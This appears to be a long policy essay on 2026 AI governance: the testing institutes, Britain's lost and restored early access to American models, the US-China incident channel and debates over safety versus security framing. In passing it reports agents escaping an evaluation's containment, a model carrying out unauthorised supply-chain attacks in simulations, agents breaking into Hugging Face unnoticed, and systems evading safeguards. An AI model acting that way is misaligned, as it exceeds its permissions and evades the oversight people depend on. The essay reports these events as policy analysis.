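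Canada's institute took on the hardest question, how much testers should reveal. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. But it says testers should withhold test questions about weapons or hacking, and anything that would teach people to jailbreak a model, an exception the AI Security Institute summarises as "selective disclosure". This is sensible advice, but it limits what the Network can do in public. A Canadian tester who finds a serious jailbreak and wants to warn a colleague abroad needs a more private channel.

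Scientific capacity does not guarantee membership in the Network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counts China and India among the countries with similar institutes, but neither belongs to the Network, although its members planned to meet at India's AI summit. Politics therefore matters here too, even though the work is technical. The United States has remained a member under a president who dislikes international AI rules, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the points agreed in February. It probably helps that the Network asks its members for advice on measurement rather than for regulation.

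### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

The Five Eyes group addressed business leaders more than specialists. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, it said that AI makes attacks easier for criminals and shortens the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), which belongs to Canada's signals intelligence agency, repeated the call to Canadian organisations.

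CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, a Reuters story, found the three-page letter light on detail. The agencies mostly gave ordinary advice, such as repairing faulty software quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be on it, though they also recommended using AI to find weaknesses. The letter shows that all five governments were willing to describe frontier AI as an urgent cyber threat, but a public letter to executives is poor evidence of what the agencies tell one another in private.

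The agreement did not cover access to the models. Earlier in June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and news outlets reported no exception for the other four Five Eyes countries. So American officials were warning their closest allies about a kind of technology while restricting those allies' citizens from using leading examples of it. The two actions are consistent if the aim was to keep the models from as many potential attackers as possible. But the order is an early sign that membership of Five Eyes does not entitle a country to American models.

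### What other members would lose

Six of the Network's members do not belong to Five Eyes: France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes but not to the Network. If the countries that test AI moved their cooperation into intelligence channels, it would include New Zealand and exclude Japan, regardless of what either could contribute to the science.

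The six would keep everything that is already public, including the Network's guides and Britain's free testing software. They would lose their say in how testers measure danger. They might also hear later about a serious flaw in a model their own hospitals and banks were using. How much this would hurt depends on what else each of them has:

- The European Union can demand information from developers under the AI Act, so it depends less on goodwill. That power is less useful if Washington keeps a model out of Europe altogether. The European Commission objected to the June restrictions on the grounds that security is a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Financial Times.
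- France is covered by the same law, and its defence and security secretariat helps steer its testing institute. It already has officials who can handle secret findings and could offer something in return.
- Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States and could seek bilateral agreements, but each would have to negotiate alone.
- Singapore has testing expertise to trade but no defence treaty with Washington.
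- Kenya, the only African member, would probably have the least to bargain with.

Sharing only within the Five Eyes would also hurt its members. Their governments work mainly in English, so they would find it harder to learn how a model behaves in Japanese or Swahili. An attacker could then use a language in which nobody had tested the safeguards.

No government has announced such a move. The Network met in Seoul a month after the Five Eyes warning, so for now the two groups operate side by side. They also do different jobs. The Network's guidance on automated testing contributes to the science of measurement, while the Five Eyes' urgent warnings about software flaws help organizations such as banks respond to attacks.

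### How Britain lost early access

Britain had more access than any other American ally, and so had the most to lose. The Star reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that received it for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 even when it limited the model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

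Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only, and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that people in Britain nonetheless feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

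AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete also played down the damage. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". His point has some merit, because a tester who has already examined Mythos 5 loses less by missing an update than by missing an entirely new model.

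On 24 September Politico reported that the problem went beyond one model, and that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI any new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

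The American official's reasons were that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model", whereas Bloomberg's story, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, describes a change of policy. Both descriptions could be right if American testers had always gone first but had not previously made the British wait until they finished.

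Washington may have begun to treat an allied government like the "trusted partners" in Trump's June order, which receive a model only after officials have examined it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the administration had also begun to approve lists of the organisations that receive Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

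Securing American systems first is a defensible aim, given the risk of theft. AISI had also failed to contain agents in one of its own evaluations, though no American official is known to have cited that failure as a reason. On 1 October AISI described recent improvements to the security of its tests and acknowledged that work remained.

Delay also harms the United States. On 28 September, while the reported request was still in force, AISI published evidence that in simulations GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install, without permission. American companies and officials can use that finding, and they would get fewer like it, or get them later, if British testers had to wait.

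### The October reversal and what is confirmed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

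*Build machines that serve us*, in The Tribune, quotes Narayan as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access. The word implies that Britain never lost access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

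Narayan's only named example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The example therefore does not show that AISI regained access to those two companies' models, although his confidence about "the latest generation" suggests that it did.

The evidence varies from one part of the story to another.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
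| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic said only US organisations had it | Confirmed |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete's letter; the Cabinet Office | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Two unnamed people in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg | Reported, with good support |
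| The national cyber director's office made the request | Politico's reporting | Reported |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request | Suspicions among British officials; the timing | Unconfirmed |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph; Narayan's speech fits | Reported, with good support |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, in public | Confirmed |

The length of the interruption is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and neither newspaper established when the White House made or withdrew its request. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, at least 40 days before the Telegraph report, and Narayan did not say whether it had regained access to that model.

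Outsiders can't confirm which models AISI tests because the British government does not publish a list. In January 2026, a written question in Parliament asked whether AISI received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Withholding this information protects the companies' plans, but it also means AISI could lose access to a model without Parliament noticing.

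### What the British case says about framing

A shared security framing was not enough to secure access. Britain lost it despite being the ally that such a framing should have protected most. Britain is a Five Eyes member, and ministers had renamed its testing institute to emphasise security. The American official's stated reason was that the companies were American, which had nothing to do with the institute's name, its remit or the trust between the two countries' intelligence agencies.

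Being a close ally probably helped Britain in other ways. No other foreign government had received Mythos for safety testing, so Britain lost access that France and Japan never had. It also seems to have recovered its position within weeks by talking to the White House. The case suggests that an ally's access is a favour, which Washington can suspend when it sees a reason to.

The episode fits the Copenhagen School's idea of securitisation better than the renaming of the British institute does. A White House office reportedly restricted what private companies could show an allied government, without publishing an order or explaining the restriction on the record. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, lists American moves to control access to models among the signs of securitisation. But the restriction was mild for an exceptional measure,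 since the companies appear to have received a request rather than a legal command, and the White House soon dropped it.

Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He wants Britain to develop more of its own AI and hardware, but that could take many years and would not give AISI a right to test American models in the meantime. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI take the cheaper precaution of doing more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British firms become trusted testers.

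### Britain and Canada combine the three

The day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement that draws on all three kinds of cooperation. It began in May 2024 as a partnership on the "Science of AI Safety", which the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced shortly before the Seoul summit. The new version is an "AI security partnership". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

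- The two countries will develop compatible standards for AI security, so that each can recognise practices the other has approved.
- They will share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".
- Their testers will regularly compare methods and findings about frontier models. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

The part about Five Eyes covers what Canada's own guidance for the Network leaves out. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute discovers a jailbreak that works on several models, it can publish the method it used to measure the danger, as the Network recommends, and send the jailbreak itself to Britain through a secure channel. The two governments have not said what counts as "sensitive reporting" or who decides, so it is unclear how often the scientists would use that channel themselves.

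Canada reached this agreement without removing "Safety" from its institute's name, and the announcement says that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently brought ministers together to discuss "AI safety". The agreement uses "security" to describe the partnership as a whole, but the testers do much the same work as before. Access to Five Eyes channels depends on membership, so Canada can use them and Japan would not qualify whatever it called its institute.

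Despite the date, Britain probably did not sign the agreement to protect itself against another American refusal. The partnership was already more than two years old, and officials had probably been working on its renewal for some time. The agreement would also offer little protection. Five Eyes includes the United States, so sending a report through its channels is not an obvious way around Washington. The agreement does not promise either country access to unreleased models, and neither government can order OpenAI or Anthropic to supply one.

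Canada may still gain more than Britain from the exchange, because British testers usually see American models first. Whether they can share what they learn will depend partly on AISI's confidentiality terms with the developers, which are not public. The two institutes don't need developers' permission to share results on models that anyone can download, such as many of the leading Chinese ones, so they could begin coordinated tests of those models immediately.

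## Talks with China and coalitions beyond the alliances

Britain and Canada can test many Chinese models without asking the Chinese government, because anyone can download them. But learning about an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, or warning Chinese officials about a British or Canadian one, requires talking to a rival government. Writers on AI policy often claim that a safety framing makes such talks possible and a security framing prevents them.

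The claim rests on the reasonable idea that governments have more reason to share information about accidents than about attacks. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down the port of Rotterdam by mistake, the company would lose customers, the Dutch would lose money and neither government would gain anything, so both would like to know how to prevent a repeat. If a Chinese intelligence service shut the port on purpose, it would want the Dutch to learn as little as possible about its methods, and the Dutch would hide which of their defences had failed.

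China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a version of this argument on 13 November 2026, when he asked American visitors for more dialogue on AI and criticised the overuse of "securitisation", according to the Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (VOV, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, because the United States justifies its limits on chip sales to China on national security grounds.

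China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement of concern, at a "safety" summit, which supports the claim. Its absence from the Network of testing institutes does not, because governments had already left China out of their plans for joint testing at the same summit.

### Enemies who cooperate

Arms control is a counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, because each regarded the other as a mortal threat. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Later treaties limited their missiles and let inspectors count them.

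A government can have a security interest in its enemy's competence. The US government wanted Soviet missile controls to work because Americans might have died if a Soviet officer had lost control of a missile.

The United States and China have already made a small agreement of this kind on AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time.

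### The agreement of September 2026

The Trump administration's AI talks with China began as part of a trade negotiation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry named the two men as their governments' leads and called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed.

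Neither leader runs a security agency or a testing institute. Bessent was already the main American official for relations with China, according to the Bloomberg story in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So leadership of the talks seems to have gone to the people who already managed the relationship, whatever the subject.

Days before the New York meeting, Bessent said he was willing to discuss risks that both countries faced. At the same time, the administration was rejecting AI companies' calls for a slowdown and stressing its race with China, according to 观察者网's *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios interview. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit he gave agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples. Most definitions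 would put uncontrolled agents under safety and cyberattacks under security, but the two governments can also share a security problem, since both can want to stop the same hackers.

Trump and Xi announced the results after their Washington summit on 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's response to Trump's preferred term.

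| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether Xi accepted the term "super intelligence" | The White House says both leaders agreed to use it | The ministry "respects the US side's wording" but did not confirm that Xi had agreed |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
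| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts nearly match, apart from the name. Neither used "safety" or "security" in these passages, and "incident" can mean an accident or an attack. The distinction hardly arises in Chinese, because *anquan* covers both safety and security. *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰卫视, describes a hotline for *anquan* incidents.

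The texts also leave out most of what officials would need to run the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. The White House also did not say which agencies would operate the channel.

The agreement is good evidence that a security framing doesn't rule out talks with a rival. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), and his officials were still talking that way when they met the Chinese. The timing probably owes more to events than to framing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it was easy to imagine the same happening to a Chinese company.

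Rivalry may still limit what the talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Whether the November exchange took place

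There is no public confirmation that it did. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and told a reporter to ask the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

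There is no known report of a meeting on that date. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited a South China Morning Post story that described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He Lifeng did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Officials may have met or spoken privately, but neither government had shown that it kept to the timetable.

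Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said in its account that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems.

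If Bessent is right, this goes further than the 2024 understanding because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But nobody has explained what human involvement means. It could mean that a general approves a whole campaign and software chooses every target, or that an officer must confirm each strike.

Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to Bloomberg, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's computing power while he led the talks. He called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the military agreement.

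### The nuclear comparison

Governments have long separated nuclear safety from nuclear security. Qi and colleagues explain that negotiators handled them separately and that laws and habits of sharing information developed differently for each. Arms control differs from both because it deals with weapons that states mean to keep.

| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Arms control and crisis agreements |
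|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Accidents | Theft and sabotage | War between states |
| Example | The 1986 convention on early notification of accidents | The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 |
| What states share | The time, place and nature of an accident, and where radiation may spread | Warnings about stolen material, and general standards of protection | Warnings of dangerous incidents and some missile launches; under later treaties, numbers of weapons |
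| What they withhold | Mainly commercial and military details | Guards, alarms and weak points | Weapon designs and war plans |

The table helps explain why people disagree about whether a security framing blocks cooperation. It largely does when "security" means protecting something from theft, because describing the protections would help a thief. But when "security" means protecting the nation from a rival, the framing can be a reason to cooperate, since the rival is the government with which a hotline is most needed.

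Qi and colleagues argue that AI risk management should explicitly include both safety and security. Negotiators could follow that advice by listing the two as separate items, since states would share different things under each. A Chinese laboratory might readily explain how it trains an agent to stop when a task is broken, but be much less willing to explain how it guards its model weights. Qi and colleagues also mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now wants nuclear safety and security specialists to work together more closely, so keeping the subjects apart has drawbacks too.

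The US-China incident channel looks most like the 1971 agreement because both deal with accidents that the other side might mistake for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's AI agent did this to a hospital in Shanghai during a test, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American computers and might reasonably suspect the NSA. Washington could use the channel to quickly identify the agent, tell Beijing that the company was stopping it and explain how to remove it.

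To help the hospital, American officials might have to describe the software flaw that the agent used, and Chinese intelligence could then use that flaw against somebody else. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the channel's survival depends on how the governments protect sensitive information. Officials could send the hospital repair instructions first and describe the flaw only after the software maker had fixed it, but the hospital might not be able to wait that long.

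### Where the comparison fails

A government usually knows when one of its nuclear weapons has gone missing or exploded, but it may not know when an AI agent has escaped. OpenAI reportedly did not notice at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a White House official with a hotline to Beijing could not have reported the attack at that point.

Another difference from nuclear weapons is that private companies own the leading American models. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The US government is still studying whether to require such reports by law. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has also called for mandatory reporting and wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

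AI safety is also harder to separate from AI capability. A better lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion larger, but a method that keeps an agent within its instructions can make it a better product or a better weapon. American officials could refuse to share such a method with China for the same reason they refuse to share chips. Methods for testing models are less awkward to share, which may be why Bessent mentioned them.

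Finally, inspectors can count missiles and weigh plutonium, but they would have trouble counting copies of a model. A promise not to build a model above a certain ability is also hard to check, because small changes to a test can move the score. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits AI, but it matters less for a hotline, which can be useful even if neither side can verify everything the other says.

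### The Call for Control

Other governments were meanwhile forming a coalition without Washington or Beijing. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission:

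- From Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
- From elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

This is the "Call for Control" that the Cabinet Office mentioned when Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. The title and date match, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is on the list.

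The signatories made three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to do their job. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted testing. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

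The statement warns of risks to both "safety and security", and its title uses the word "control". It was a response to AI systems that had evaded safeguards and entered other people's computers, one of the cases where the safety and security framings are hardest to separate.

The list of signatories doesn't follow existing alliances. Five of the Network's ten members signed (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore), but only two of the Five Eyes countries did. Democracies signed alongside the United Arab Emirates, so a shared political system wasn't required. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

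Without the United States and China, the signatories have little direct power over most frontier developers. The European Union is the main exception, because it can enforce the AI Act against companies that offer models there. The statement is not binding, creates no UN agency and sets no thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless welcomed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

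Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the civil-liberties group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants governments to use existing laws instead, including European AI rules and laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that prosecutors don't need a treaty, but countries like Kenya and Moldova would struggle to enforce their own laws against a Californian company, and they have the most to gain from an international body.

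Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is a useful precedent for gathering reports and agreeing on standards. It is a weaker precedent for verification, because its inspectors can measure nuclear material, while AI inspectors would first have to agree on a test. Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

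### Britain's absence and its G20 year

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" from the statement. This was odd because Britain hosted the first AI summit and has the best-known testing institute. In the same UN session, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement on AI.

It is unclear why Britain did not sign. Britain depended on Washington's goodwill for early access to American models and lacked Anthropic's newest one that month, so ministers may have wanted to avoid a public demand that Trump was likely to dislike. This explanation is speculative, and Canada signed despite its own close ties to the United States. The statement remains open, so Britain could still sign.

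Burnham has promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Cabinet Office says Britain will "bring the right partners together on the key issues", which leaves the agenda almost entirely open. The choice of forum is more informative, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, while neither the Network nor Five Eyes includes China. The European Union and five of the countries that signed the Call for Control are also G20 members.

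The G20 works by consensus, which gives Trump an effective veto. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi spoke of coordinating to prevent AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Britain would probably have the best chance of getting agreement on incident reporting. The Call for Control asks for it, Washington and Beijing have agreed to a channel for it, and British ministers plan to require it at home. Trump could also accept a duty to report accidents without limiting how fast American companies develop their models.

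## Arguments about the effects and merits of a security framing

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a security framing changes what governments do, and about whether governments should want one. These disputes are separate, so a critic may think the framing does serious harm or that ministers use it only as rhetoric. A supporter may value it because it helps secure money from a reluctant legislature, even if the testers' work stays the same.

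### The causal argument and its rivals

The argument that framing changes policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who adopt a framing name a threat, such as a faulty product or a hostile state.
2. The government gives the work to the agency that knows most about that threat.
3. That agency brings its own tests, secrecy rules and foreign partners.
4. Therefore a change of framing changes the tests, the secrecy and the partners.

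Trump's June 2026 order on AI and hacking is the best example of a security framing. It treats hacking as the main danger and gives the NSA the final say on which models count as dangerous, based on a classified test. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

Other explanations could produce the same result. Each one also predicts something that the causal argument does not.

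| Rival explanation | Its distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| A jump in models' hacking ability | Security agencies gain work soon after an alarming model or incident, whatever officials were saying before, and the work is mostly about hacking |
| Personal and party politics | The lead moves when somebody gains or loses the leader's favour, sometimes to a body with no relevant expertise |
| Industry lobbying | Officials talk about foreign threats but keep the rules for companies voluntary |
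| A new name to protect an old programme | Staff continue their old work, including work that does not fit the new name |
| Agencies shape the framing | Different agencies describe AI differently at the same time, each in the terms of its existing job |

### Whether officials mean the threat they name

If a minister renames a body to protect it from critics, the new name is weak evidence of the minister's concerns. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, explains why people who care about safety might encourage such a change. He thinks Republicans have little interest in regulating AI as a commercial technology but might agree to make it more reliable if they saw it as strategic. He also imagines policy organisations saying "Quick, rename the safety institute!" as they rush to follow the trend.

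The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the British renaming, acknowledged that a name can change without anything else changing, but warned that Britain might narrow its focus.

The British institute's later research supports both views. Its staff kept studying loss of control, and even emotional relationships with chatbots, as one would expect if ministers were protecting a programme. They also stopped studying bias, which supports the causal argument. However, Vice-President Vance had complained about ideological bias in AI three days earlier, so ministers may have dropped the part of the programme most likely to annoy the US administration.

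Companies have their own reasons to cite a foreign threat. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines AI developers' submissions to the White House on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and objected to a patchwork of state rules. Google also cited national security in asking Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Leicht adds that a security framing protects established developers from newcomers, because a start-up would struggle to match their government contacts and secure facilities.

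The June order gave the companies much of what they had asked for. It brought them closer to the security agencies without requiring a licence for any model. But lobbying is a poor explanation for the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, since no developer would ask the government to cut off its customers. Lobbying also doesn't explain why the NSA gained influence at the expense of CAISI, the civilian testing center that OpenAI wanted to strengthen.

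### How the work reaches an agency

The jump in AI's hacking ability is the strongest rival explanation for the timing of the move towards security agencies. The White House acted within months of seeing what Mythos could do, and its order deals almost entirely with hacking. In Britain, security bodies gained their largest new tasks about 20 months after ministers adopted the security name, and only after AI agents had broken into real organisations. Leicht argued in 2025 that commercial and political obstacles would slow any move towards security agencies unless an external shock overcame them, and Mythos looks like such a shock.

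However, AI models' new abilities don't explain which government body gets to test them. British and American officials both saw what Mythos could do, but the Americans gave the decisive role in testing to an intelligence agency, while the British left testing with a civilian institute. The Americans had another option, because CAISI already had people who could test models' hacking abilities.

Politics explains some of these choices better than expertise does. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. The Treasury won the job of coordinating repairs to software flaws. The head of the federal personnel office became a vice chair of the president's AI task force, though that office would not be the first choice if agencies were matched to threats.

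It is also unclear how much expertise security agencies have. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and said the government relied on companies because it could not evaluate models independently. These open-ended comments were about policymakers, so they don't show that the NSA's hackers lack skill, but they make it doubtful that an agency good at hacking would also be good at judging why a model disobeys its instructions.

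The premise that framing determines which agency leads may have cause and effect reversed. Guo and Zhang trace differences between American, European and Chinese policy to "institutional logics", meaning each system's established ways of working. On this view, an agency describes AI in terms of the job it already does. The European Commission, for example, treats AI as a matter of product regulation because it regulates products and has no power over national security. If this is right, giving AI work to the NSA would produce more security language, and a researcher who saw only that the two occur together could easily mistake the language for the cause.

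### Whether habits travel with the agency

Intelligence agencies bring secrecy with them, but a civilian agency can also become secretive without a change in who runs it. The Commerce Department took down the page that named CAISI's new testing partners, and White House officials later reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI was part of NIST, a standards agency, when both happened, which suggests that secrecy does not depend mainly on which agency is in charge.

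The need for secrecy also depends on the subject being tested. Any tester with the correct answers to questions about nerve agents has to hide them, whether at a spy agency or a university. NIST's new evaluation platform, which Kelley reported on in July 2026, also withholds its test data, but it does so to keep the grading fair.

The argument about foreign partners is even weaker. If the causal argument were right, Britain, a close intelligence ally, would have been among the last countries to lose early access to American models, but it temporarily lost that access. The companies' nationality was a better predictor of access.

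### The published case for a security framing

Supporters of a security framing have a serious case, though they are harder to find in academic journals than its critics. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* begins by arguing that no major AI company can stop a sophisticated foreign government from stealing its best models, and that a thief could then easily remove the safeguards and use the model against Americans. It also warns that an adversary could secretly insert harmful behaviour into a model. An agency focused only on accidents would probably miss both dangers.

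*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes mandatory duties for developers, modelled on American rules for other security-critical industries. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, and then report incidents to a government agency, which would help change the developer's security and safety procedures. Apart from its name, the regime looks much like how governments already handle aviation accidents.

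The four main benefits that supporters claim are political durability, money, access to secret knowledge and speed.

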